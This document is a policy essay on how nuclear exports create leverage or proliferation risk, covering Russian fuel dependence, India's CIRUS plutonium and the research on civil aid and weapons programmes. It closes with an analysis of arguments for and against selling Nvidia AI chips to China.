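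It is hard to show how much influence Russia has gained from its nuclear deals. It has nuclear agreements of some kind with 54 countries, but many are only statements of intent. The governments that stayed closest to Moscow after 2022 usually depended on it for other things as well. Belarus borrowed from Russia for its first nuclear plant, but it also relied on Russia for oil, gas and defence. Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán opposed European sanctions on Russian nuclear trade. The country's only nuclear plant is a Russian design and it had ordered two more reactors from Rosatom, but it also bought Russian oil and gas. Finland had much less at stake, and in May 2022 a Finnish company cancelled its contract for a reactor from Rosatom, which owned about a third of the project.

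Large loans also give the buyer some power over the supplier. If Russia refused to fuel the Bangladeshi plant, Bangladesh could refuse to repay about $11 billion. A supplier that has lent so much needs the plant to run and earn money.

Competition from Russia and China has again put pressure on the United States to loosen its terms. Brennan reported in 2025 that, to compete with China, the Trump administration was considering letting Saudi Arabia enrich uranium. The July 2026 agreement left that possibility open.

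### Replacing Russian fuel assemblies

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested how well buyers could do without Russian fuel. Russian-designed reactors use hexagonal fuel assemblies, while most Western designs use square ones. For many Russian-designed reactors, Rosatom's fuel company was the only manufacturer of the hexagonal assemblies.

Westinghouse had been working on a substitute for Russian fuel since the 1990s. It supplied the Czech plant at Temelín for about ten years, but some assemblies bent and leaked, and the operator went back to Russian fuel in 2010. Ukraine put its first trial assemblies into a reactor in 2005 and received a larger batch in 2009. Ukrainian engineers found damage in 2012, and Westinghouse had to strengthen the design before Ukraine loaded more in 2015. Helmeci and Goldman date the end of Ukraine's purchases from Russia to 2020. But two smaller reactors at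 Rivne needed a different assembly, and the first of them did not receive Westinghouse fuel until September 2023.

A determined buyer would need less time than the 18 years Ukraine took from its first trial. Russia was still delivering fuel for most of that period, and Ukraine had little reason to hurry before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Once Westinghouse had a design that worked, other customers moved faster. Operators in Bulgaria, Finland and the Czech Republic signed contracts in 2022, and Slovakia followed in 2023. Bulgaria loaded its first Westinghouse assemblies in 2024, about a year and a half after signing.

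The European Union spent about $35 million on the research, with €2 million going to a first project from 2015 to 2017 and more than €30 million to two others after the invasion. Helmeci and Goldman estimate that a complete switch would cut payments to Russia from countries other than Ukraine by about $433 million a year, so the research cost about as much as one month of those payments. The $35 million excludes Westinghouse's own spending, Ukraine's costs and anything utilities pay above the Russian price.

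Some of the new contracts may change little. Slovakia and Hungary also signed with the French company Framatome, which cannot yet make these assemblies to its own design. It may have to use a Russian licence and a joint factory with Rosatom's fuel company. If so, both countries would still rely on Russian technology.

Russia cut off gas to Bulgaria and Finland in 2022 but kept delivering reactor fuel. Cutting off fuel would have given Russia little leverage, because many utilities had enough fuel assemblies in storage to keep running for a year or more, and stopping deliveries would have sent every remaining customer to Westinghouse. Helmeci and Goldman want Western governments to prepare in the same way for Chinese reactors, by designing and testing fuel for them before many countries buy the reactors. They propose keeping enough know-how to expand production in a crisis, rather than building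 factories for all that fuel.

### The American ban on Russian enrichment

The United States itself came to rely on Russian enrichment. In the early 1990s, a trade case brought by American uranium producers largely closed the American market to commercial Russian enrichment. But in 1993 Washington agreed to a 20-year purchase of Russian warhead uranium, diluted for use in reactors. The deal removed a large amount of bomb material and brought Russia badly needed money. It also delayed a decision on how to replace the old American enrichment plants, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*. The company that had taken over the plants closed the last one in 2013 and soon went bankrupt. American utilities kept buying from Russia, which has about 40 per cent of the world enrichment market.

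By 2022 Russia provided about a quarter of the enrichment for American reactors. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in May 2024, more than two years after Russia invaded Ukraine. The ban took effect that August, but the Energy Department can grant waivers until the end of 2027 to utilities that have no other workable source, or when imports are in the national interest. The law allows waivers for up to 464 tonnes in 2026 and slightly less in 2027. The 2026 limit is roughly a year's fuel for 20 large reactors, and the country has more than 90 reactors. In November 2024 Russia responded with temporary limits on its own sales to the United States, also with exceptions.

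Replacing the Russian supply is slow because it requires new enrichment capacity, whereas Europe's reactor operators mainly needed a new fuel design. The only large enrichment plant in the United States belongs to Urenco, which three European governments set up partly to escape American control of the market. In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to add capacity, including Orano, the French successor to the company that ran Eurodif. Their new plants are not due until around the end of the decade or later, so American utilities will have to rely on stocks, existing plants and imports from Europe for at least a year or two after the waivers end.

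## Whether civil nuclear sales helped buyers toward weapons

Civil nuclear trade can make a buyer dependent on its supplier, but it also gives the buyer material, equipment and trained people. India used these to make a nuclear explosive. How close other buyers could get to one depends mostly on what the supplier sells. Researchers who have compared many countries disagree about whether ordinary exports, such as reactors and training, raise the risk of proliferation at all.

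### India's plutonium

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up near Bombay in 1960. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. India had its own uranium and learned to make the fuel, so it did not depend on foreign enrichment for CIRUS, though it later did for Tarapur.

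India promised both suppliers that it would use their goods for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement provided for inspections or specified whether a nuclear explosion could count as peaceful. That was a real question at the time, because American and Soviet engineers were studying nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging canals. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used the reactor to make an explosive. Indira Gandhi replied that there was no need to settle a hypothetical case. India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its word.

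CIRUS produced only 40 megawatts of heat and no electricity. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so 250 days at full power would yield about 10 kilograms. A large power reactor discharges more than 20 times as much plutonium each year, but 10 kilograms is still above the IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb.

India also had foreign help with the reprocessing plant it needed to separate the plutonium. Fuhrmann (2008), in his doctoral thesis *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, recounts that India built the plant between 1958 and 1964 with chemical equipment bought in the United States and Europe. Sellers raised few objections because most governments then considered reprocessing a civilian activity. The United States also gave considerable help by training Indian staff. Fuhrmann nevertheless lists India and Taiwan as the only countries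 that developed reprocessing "indigenously", so a program classed that way can still have relied heavily on foreign help.

He also quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote in 1978 that Canada and the United States had given this help before India showed much interest in explosives. If she was right, India acquired the means to make a bomb before it set out to get one, rather than using research as cover. India's war with China and China's first bomb test came later.

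Terms that suppliers adopted later would have made this route much harder. An explicit ban on nuclear explosives would have removed India's legal argument, and inspectors at CIRUS would have noticed if fuel went missing. Requiring supplier consent for reprocessing would probably have helped most, because India would have broken its agreement when it first reprocessed CIRUS fuel without consent in the mid-1960s, years before it had a device to test. Whole-country safeguards would have put the new reprocessing plant under inspection, and export limits on reprocessing equipment would have delayed the plant's construction.

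India might have refused such terms, as it did in 1978 when the United States asked for whole-country inspections. Even if it had accepted and then cheated, Canada and the United States could have done little about CIRUS, because the reactor could run without further deliveries. Its heavy water lasts for years and India made the fuel. Tarapur, by contrast, would have stopped without American enriched uranium.

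### Counting agreements, plants and reactors

Fuhrmann (2009) argued in *Spreading Temptation* that India's experience was typical, though India had unusually good scientists and a large state behind them, so it may not have been. He collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. He found this even for help that suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing reactors.

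His explanation is that civil aid makes a bomb cheaper and more tempting, because leaders with skilled nuclear staff start to consider what else those staff could do. In a Council on Foreign Relations post about a later book, he added that the danger is greatest when a country goes through an international crisis after receiving the aid. India's history fits that sequence.

In his thesis, an earlier version of this work, Fuhrmann estimated the yearly risk that a country without a weapons programme would start one, allowing for its wealth, industry, alliances and conflicts. Each additional agreement raised that risk by 11 per cent. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year its weapons programme is often said to have begun. Fuhrmann put its risk 88 per cent higher in 1978 than in 1968, which is eight times 11. But effects compound in this type of model, so eight more agreements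 should multiply the risk by 1.11⁸, an increase of about 130 per cent. A long-running rivalry with another country raised the risk by 868 per cent.

The number of agreements is a crude measure of help, since a training scheme counts as much as a reactor. Luxembourg had 63 agreements and India 39, yet Luxembourg never started building a power reactor. Miller found more than 20 countries in the data that signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a plant. The estimate also depends heavily on the other factors included in the model. Without them, each agreement raises the risk by only 1.7 per cent, because many of the countries with the most agreements were rich, safe European states. Fuhrmann was right to adjust for wealth and safety, but doing so increases the estimate sixfold, so its reliability depends on how well he measured them.

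In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow linked the IAEA's technical aid on the fuel cycle to a higher chance of a weapons programme. But governments request this aid, and one that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for help with uranium or spent fuel. The aid may therefore be as much a sign of its plans as a cause of them.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, excluded ordinary aid and studied what he called sensitive assistance: help with designing or building a bomb, significant amounts of weapon-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries received such assistance between 1945 and 2000. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in those years, China, Israel and Pakistan had received it.

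After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and other factors, Kroenig found that recipients were about eight times as likely as other countries to acquire a bomb in a given year. The estimate is very imprecise, since his standard error implies a 95 per cent range from roughly 2 to 28 times. He also found that countries that had received help with building research or power reactors were less likely to get the bomb, though the difference was statistically significant only in some versions of his analysis. He suggested that these countries may have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain of giving up weapons in return for civil help.

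Kroenig's main result depends on three countries: Israel, Pakistan and China. It holds if he leaves out any one of them and disappears if he leaves out two. None of the three was an ordinary customer. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israelis watch its nuclear tests. China gave Pakistan weapon-grade uranium and a design. The Soviet Union helped China with enrichment and reprocessing because it wanted to strengthen China against a possible American attack. Japan and Brazil were closer to commercial buyers, and neither built a bomb. Japan got reprocessing technology from France, and Brazil got enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany. The study is good evidence that a country gets a bomb sooner when another government wants to help it, but weaker evidence about what a buyer would do with an enrichment plant sold for profit and kept under inspection.

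India also shows how hard it is to classify aid. Kroenig counts it as having had no sensitive assistance, although it bought foreign equipment for its reprocessing plant and sent staff for American training. He acknowledges that sensitive assistance is often hard to distinguish from other aid in practice. If he had counted India as a recipient, it would have been a fourth success supporting his argument, even though it is the case that best illustrates Fuhrmann's.

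Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and he replied in the same journal, which had also published his article. Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kroenig's main result is about finishing a bomb, while the 11 per cent in Fuhrmann's thesis is about starting a programme. When Fuhrmann added Kroenig's measure of sensitive assistance to his own model, the effect of each agreement fell only from about 10 to 9 per cent. Sensitive assistance predicted new programmes in one version of the model but not in others. Ordinary aid could therefore lead governments to try for a bomb, and sensitive aid could determine which of them succeed.

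Miller's 2017 article is the closest thing to a later retest, although he changed the question. He counted power reactors, operating or under construction, instead of agreements, and looked at whether countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. Countries with such reactors had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a programme in any given year, compared with 0.20 per cent for the rest. The 0.51 per cent figure comes from about four programmes in 780 country-years (one country observed for one year).

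Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. Once Miller allowed for that, their odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times those of other countries, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Heavy industry multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that sought a bomb after 1954, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. Another 28 countries had power reactors and never seriously sought a weapon.

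With so few cases, Miller cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. North Korea briefly had power reactors under construction before its first test. Moving it to the group with energy programmes changes the success rates considerably, to five in ten for that group and two in seven for the other. Miller also leaves out research reactors, so his findings do not cover the kind of reactor that gave India its plutonium.

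### Why reactors might hold a buyer back

Power reactors give a country more nuclear skill, but they did not seem to lead to more bombs. Miller argued that this is because reactors attract foreign attention and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

He used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programmes in 15 countries to test whether foreign governments are better at detecting such programmes in countries with nuclear power. The Americans underestimated the programme in 15 per cent of cases where the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and in 52 per cent of cases where it did not. But they overestimated it in 48 per cent of cases with reactors and 15 per cent without. They were right about a third of the time in both groups. This looks more like suspicion than better detection, although suspicion can be enough to make a government intervene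 early, as the United States did in South Korea.

The CIA made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In 1983 it reported that it could identify no nuclear weapons programme there, and judged that Iraq could not have a weapons capability by the 1990s unless a foreign supplier soon provided a sizeable reactor, preferably a power reactor. By then Iraq was secretly working on enrichment, which did not require a reactor.

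The evidence that buyers feared losing their supply comes mostly from Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan. All four were allied to the United States or friendly with it, and Miller calls them easy cases for his argument. Fear of sanctions did not stop France, India, Pakistan or South Africa, which also had energy programmes, from pursuing nuclear weapons. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan. South Africa's leaders expected to remain under sanctions because of apartheid whether or not they gave up the bomb.

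Miller's argument could also explain why Fuhrmann, Brown and Kaplow found a danger and he did not. A country that gets a fifth of its electricity from imported fuel has a lot to lose if it is caught building a bomb. A country that has received only some training or a small IAEA project has gained useful skills and would lose little if the help stopped. On this view, a large civil programme can be safer than a small one, provided suppliers are willing to stop deliveries.

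### Who buys and who is allowed to buy

None of these researchers could assign reactors to countries at random. Governments that want a bomb may seek civil aid, which would make the aid seem more dangerous than it is. In France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, construction of the first power reactors began after the weapons programme did. Researchers can deal with those cases by checking the dates, but a government may be interested in a bomb for years before it starts a recognisable programme.

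Suppose 20 countries out of 100 privately want a bomb, and each of them has a 40 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, whether or not it signs nuclear agreements. The other 80 will never start one. Fifteen of the 20 sign many agreements because they want the expertise, and 25 of the 80 also sign many. On average, six of the 40 countries with many agreements will start a programme, or 15 per cent, compared with two of the other 60, or about 3 per cent. The agreements therefore appear to multiply the risk by 4.5.

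If suppliers sell only to countries they trust, comparing buyers with non-buyers can hide a real effect of the sales. If a sale doubles a trusted country's proliferation risk from 2 to 4 per cent, that country will look no more dangerous than an untrusted one that got nothing and had a 4 per cent risk from the start. The United States did keep Libya from getting a power reactor, but Miller found little sign that suppliers often withheld sales in this way.

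Suppliers clearly choose their buyers, mostly for strategic reasons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they favour allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, also found that governments were more likely to give sensitive assistance to countries with which they shared an enemy, and he found no support for the idea that they did it for money. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier probably has its own reasons to want a bomb.

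Countries that received sensitive assistance had a long-running rival in 76 per cent of the years Kroenig observed, against 27 per cent for other countries, and were far more likely to have heavy industry. He therefore compared them with the most similar countries that had received no such help, and the estimated effect rose from about eight times to 13 times. This comparison accounts only for differences he could measure, so it leaves out how badly a government wanted the bomb, which may matter most.

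The small number of weapons programmes also limits how much anyone can learn from them. Miller notes that statistical studies have reported more than 30 significant predictors of the spread of nuclear weapons. The data sets they use contain around 20 programmes, so some of these predictors are probably due to chance.

### What each export leaves with the buyer

The physical steps to a bomb indicate which exports are most dangerous more reliably than the statistics do. Making the explosive material is the hardest step, so the most dangerous exports are those that let the buyer make it without further help. The table ranks the main exports roughly from least to most dangerous, assuming that inspectors check whatever the supplier has delivered.

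| Export | What it adds towards a bomb | What the supplier can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched fuel | Little, unless the buyer can enrich or reprocess it | The next delivery |
| Light-water power reactor | Plutonium, but inside spent fuel | Fuel, parts and service |
| General nuclear training | Skills that shorten any later programme | Only further training |
| Heavy-water research reactor | Plutonium, possibly from the buyer's own uranium | Little |
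| Reprocessing plant | Separated plutonium | Little once the plant works |
| Enrichment plant | Bomb material, if the buyer enriches far enough | Little, and the buyer can also replace imported fuel |
| Weapon-grade material or a bomb design | A large part of the bomb itself | Nothing that matters |

The exports near the top also give the supplier the most leverage, because the buyer keeps needing deliveries. The order in the middle is debatable, since a research reactor is of little use for making a weapon unless the buyer can reprocess its fuel. Safeguards matter for all of these exports. A government that secretly built a reprocessing plant could get far more plutonium from a power reactor than India got from CIRUS.

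Fuhrmann would not call anything on the list safe, because he thinks no nuclear aid is "proliferation-proof". Kroenig's and Miller's results suggest that reactors add little or no risk on average. Fuhrmann's data on agreements do not refute those results, because they don't separate reactors from the many other things the agreements cover. The ranking can hold even if the lower-risk exports carry some risk, and a supplier that had to choose would do much better to sell fuel and power reactors than enrichment or reprocessing plants.

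Most of these studies also do not count the capability a country can gain without building a bomb. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programmes. He thinks pressure and the threat of sanctions kept several from going further, which would mean their restraint depends on that pressure continuing.

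Suppliers cannot take knowledge back. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and finished a research reactor for the country in 1965. In the 1980s North Korea built another reactor itself, and it used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 2006. Fuhrmann's thesis treats aid as permanent because a country still knew in 1980 what it had learned in 1970. When Israel bombed Iraq's French-supplied reactor in 1981, it destroyed the equipment, but Iraqi scientists kept their training.

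However, general knowledge is not enough to make a plant work. Kroenig recounts that Iraq spent the next ten years and billions of dollars trying one enrichment method after another and still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. Pakistan, by contrast, had Chinese technicians who stayed until its enrichment plant was running. Engineers learn much of what they need to know by operating the machines, so a supplier passes on more by helping to run a sensitive plant than by teaching nuclear physics.

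Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear aid often hampers weapons programmes in developing countries, because it gives scientists foreign contacts and more freedom to criticise their government or leave. Yugoslavia received generous aid from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe when controls on its use were minimal. Its scientists became less willing to go along with Josip Broz Tito's government, and many went abroad, which Hymans believes hastened the collapse of the country's nuclear programme.

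## The argument for selling older American chips to China

Since 2025, officials in the Trump administration and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have argued that the United States gains more by selling China somewhat outdated AI chips than by refusing. On 15 July 2025, as Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He wanted the United States to stay one step ahead of what China could build "so they keep buying our chips", and called the chips on offer America's "fourth best", as Rabello reported in *Lutnick* (2025).

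David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, talked more about Huawei, the company that designs China's leading AI chips. On the same day, he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). He explained his reasoning that autumn in remarks quoted in The Daily Wire's *Trump Admin Faces Critical AI Decision*. He said Huawei would like China to ban American chips so that it could have the huge Chinese market to itself and then use its size to win abroad. Sacks also said the United States needs rare earths from China and has to offer something in return, a reason that has little to do with dependence.

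Huang made the longest case in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said American policy was "conceding" the world's second-largest computing market and had pushed Chinese developers onto Chinese hardware. He took the same position in December in remarks for two House committees, saying "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that the world's AI should run on American technology and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers.

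Together, these statements amount to the following argument:

1. China can already make AI chips, and it will make better ones whether or not the United States sells to it.
2. American sales take customers away from Huawei, along with revenue and the programmers who would otherwise improve its software.
3. Programmers who build on CUDA, Nvidia's software, find it hard to leave, so Chinese companies will keep buying Nvidia's chips.
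4. American companies spend the revenue on research, which keeps them ahead.
5. The United States should therefore sell China chips slightly better than China can make, and keep the best for itself.

The strategy resembles limit pricing, except that the seller keeps the rival out with better quality as well as a low price.

### How many AI chips China can make

Huang told Patel that China has plenty of chips. He said it makes 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips and that Huawei had just shipped "millions" in a record year. Each Chinese chip is weaker than Nvidia's, but China has so much spare electricity that it can link more of them together.

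Refusing to sell will not keep China out of AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, even though export controls limited its computing power. The Hudson Institute adds that companies can run finished models on weaker chips if they have enough of them, so controls on chips like the H200 can delay China's use of AI but not prevent it.

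But mainstream chips, the kind in cars and appliances, are much easier to make than AI chips. An AI chip needs a processor with very small transistors and, beside it, high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. American and allied controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. As a result, China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, and Chinese firms are only beginning to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity.

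Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. In computing power, Epoch puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much. Much of Huawei's production relies on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total use a slower kind.

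Cheap electricity can't make up for this, because China is short of chips. Even under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch expects Huawei to make only 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China can build AI chips, but for the rest of this decade it will probably build far fewer than its companies want.

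### Whether Huawei needs customers

This shortage undermines the argument that selling American chips would take market share from Huawei. Suppose Chinese companies want 4 million H100 equivalents in a year and Huawei can make 900,000. If Nvidia sells them 2 million, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China ends up with 2.9 million instead of 900,000. Nvidia would have to sell 3.1 million before another American chip would take a sale from Huawei.

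The 4 million figure is invented, but there is good evidence that demand exceeds supply. In January 2026 Yao Shunyu, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent, said that "the main bottleneck is production capacity", according to congressional testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. Chinese officials were reportedly rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. Cao's *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei* also quotes analysts who expected demand to be large enough for both American and Chinese chips.

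American sales could still hurt Huawei even if they took no orders away from it. Huawei might have to lower its prices, which would leave it less money for research. It could also get less help from customers in improving its software. Epoch describes how Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies pushed it to its limits and found its faults. Chinese laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips now have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei. If they could buy the H200, they would probably spend less time on Huawei's problems.

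This is the best form of Sacks's argument, but the Chinese government can counter the strategy. It can order companies to buy some domestic chips, and in December 2025 it was considering up to $70 billion in support for its chipmakers, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. That month, Sacks said Beijing had worked out what the Americans were trying to do.

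The argument may get stronger over time. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Once Huawei can make more chips than it can easily sell, competition from Nvidia would hurt it much more.

Patel asked Huang how Nvidia could be sure of beating Huawei on quality if China would do just as well without Nvidia. Huang answered that buyers take the only option they have when there is no better one. That explains Huawei's record year, but in saying so, Huang also concedes that Chinese buyers would be better off with Nvidia's chips, which is what worries his opponents.

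### How firmly CUDA holds its users

Huang's other main claim is that computing customers don't switch easily. Patel pointed out that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones sold well in China, but Chinese companies still overtook them there. Huang replied, "We are not a car." A driver can change brands in a day, he said, but whole industries have built their software around x86 and Arm, the processor designs inside most personal computers and phones. He also said that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that the United States should not give them up.

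Large AI companies have switched chips, however. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (September 2025) that Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips but had since moved most of its computing to chips from Amazon and Google. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. CNAS argues that if American companies can do this without political pressure, Chinese companies with strong encouragement from their government probably can too.

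That comparison makes switching look easier than it would be for Chinese laboratories. Google designs its own chips and has spent years on their software, and Anthropic moved to mature chips with help from the companies that made them. Chinese laboratories would have to move to weaker chips with worse software. In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

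DeepSeek has had more success adapting its finished models to run on Chinese chips, which is generally easier than training models on them. Huawei has also published much of its software so that outsiders can improve it, and designed the Ascend 950 to be more familiar to CUDA programmers. The companies with the most hand-tuned CUDA code also have the most engineers to rewrite it.

CUDA therefore probably delays a move away from Nvidia by some years, though the quality of the alternative matters at least as much as habit. The delay is very valuable to Nvidia, which can make new sales in the meantime, but less valuable to a government that wants leverage. Chinese companies that fear a cut-off have a reason to write software that runs on both Nvidia's chips and the alternatives while they still buy from Nvidia.

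### Generators that fall behind

CNAS's main objection is that selling chips is like selling generators rather than electricity. A power company can cut off a customer it wants to punish, but the owner of a generator decides what to use it for and can add machines from other makers over time. CNAS concludes that the United States would keep more influence by renting out computing power or selling access to American AI models.

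The comparison is accurate for work already under way. If China's military were using H200s to run a model that breaks into computer networks, ending sales would not interrupt that work.

But AI developers also need new chips to keep up with competitors, and here the comparison works less well. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) reports that the computing power used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to train a leading model in three months, and then loses its supplier. After one year, training a leading model on the same chips would take more than 12 months, and after two years it would take more than four years. Better methods would let the laboratory do more with the same chips, but competitors who could still buy chips would benefit from those methods too.

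A threat to stop sales could therefore matter to China if China had no other source of growth and had not prepared. Preparing is fairly easy because chips and their parts keep well in storage. In the last months of 2024, before American controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks. Epoch estimates that this was enough for one to two million Huawei chips and would last into 2026. A buyer that expected the United States to cut off H200s could stockpile them in the same way.

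Rush Doshi and Chris McGuire, two critics of the sales, argued that selling chips would use up American leverage by "turning scarcity into stockpiles". FDD's *China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips* (2025) quotes the phrase with approval. China's chip shortage already gives the United States something to bargain with. Each shipment eases the shortage a little, and the United States can't take the chips back.

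### Money for American research

Huang put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion a year in 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence analysts thought the H200 alone could bring in $10 billion a year. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China.

It is less clear that this money would pay for additional research. Nvidia has had trouble making enough chips for its American customers. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the H200 needs much of the same memory, manufacturing and packaging capacity as Nvidia's newer chips. When that capacity is short, a chip for China replaces one for another customer, and Nvidia gains only the difference in profit. Huang also told Patel that Nvidia invests in American AI laboratories that can't afford its chips, so the company doesn't seem short of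 research money.

Sales that help Nvidia can also hurt other American companies. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that chip sales would probably increase competition for American companies that sell models and applications. CFR adds that Chinese cloud companies, which had no large AI data centres abroad in 2025, could begin to build them. Huang thinks limiting sales for this reason would sacrifice chipmakers for the sake of model developers. "Why are you so fixated on that AI model?" he asked Patel. He is right that chips are an American industry too, but his argument was about keeping the whole country ahead, so losses in other American industries have to count against it.

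### What Chinese buyers would gain

American export rules compare chips by total processing performance, the number of calculations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. The H200 can do 1,979 trillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. This score matters most for training. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the memory and the processor, often matters more for running a finished model.

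| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300, the top chip of 2025 | About 54,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin, new in late 2026 | About 140,000 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, from 2025 | About 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026 | About 8,000 | 4 |

Huawei's newer chip, the 950, scores lower than its older one, the 910C. One likely reason is that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company made many of the 910C's processors, before the American government discovered that a front company was buying them for Huawei. The 950 relies much more on SMIC. The scores overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, since DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C achieved only about 60 per cent of an H100's performance in practice.

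Selling the H20 was much less of a concession than selling the H200. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, but its fast memory makes it good value for running some models. The H200 is good at both training and running models. In December 2025, American companies were still using it and the related H100 in most of the world's largest known AI computing clusters.

Price matters too, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Epoch puts the B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes that the 950DT will cost about $20,000. IFP found that the H200 offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, which implies a price of around $24,000. At these prices, all three chips provide about the same bandwidth per dollar. In training with 8-bit numbers, the H200 provides about 70 per cent as much processing per dollar as the B300, so a Chinese laboratory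 could match an American training cluster by spending around 50 per cent more. If American laboratories learn to train with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't calculate with, the Chinese laboratory would have to spend about five times as much as the American one.

The number of chips sold would largely determine how much computing power China gains. IFP estimated in December 2025 that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because it depends on Chinese demand and the use of 4-bit numbers. IFP had earlier estimated that selling the B30A, a half-strength version of the B300 that Trump refused to approve, would reduce the American lead from 31 times to less than four times.

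CFR calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would get more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. CFR used high-end estimates of Chinese production to avoid overstating the effect. Based on Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output, the same sale would more than quadruple the 2026 supply, from 880,000 H100 equivalents to almost 3.9 million, since an H200 has the same processing power as an H100.

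These figures show what large sales could do, but Nvidia's H200 sales to China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### Amodei's case for refusing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a statement the company published in July 2026 that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines to make them. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He relies on scaling laws, the observation that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Since China can make only a limited number of chips, he concludes that it can't build better models than the United States without American chips.

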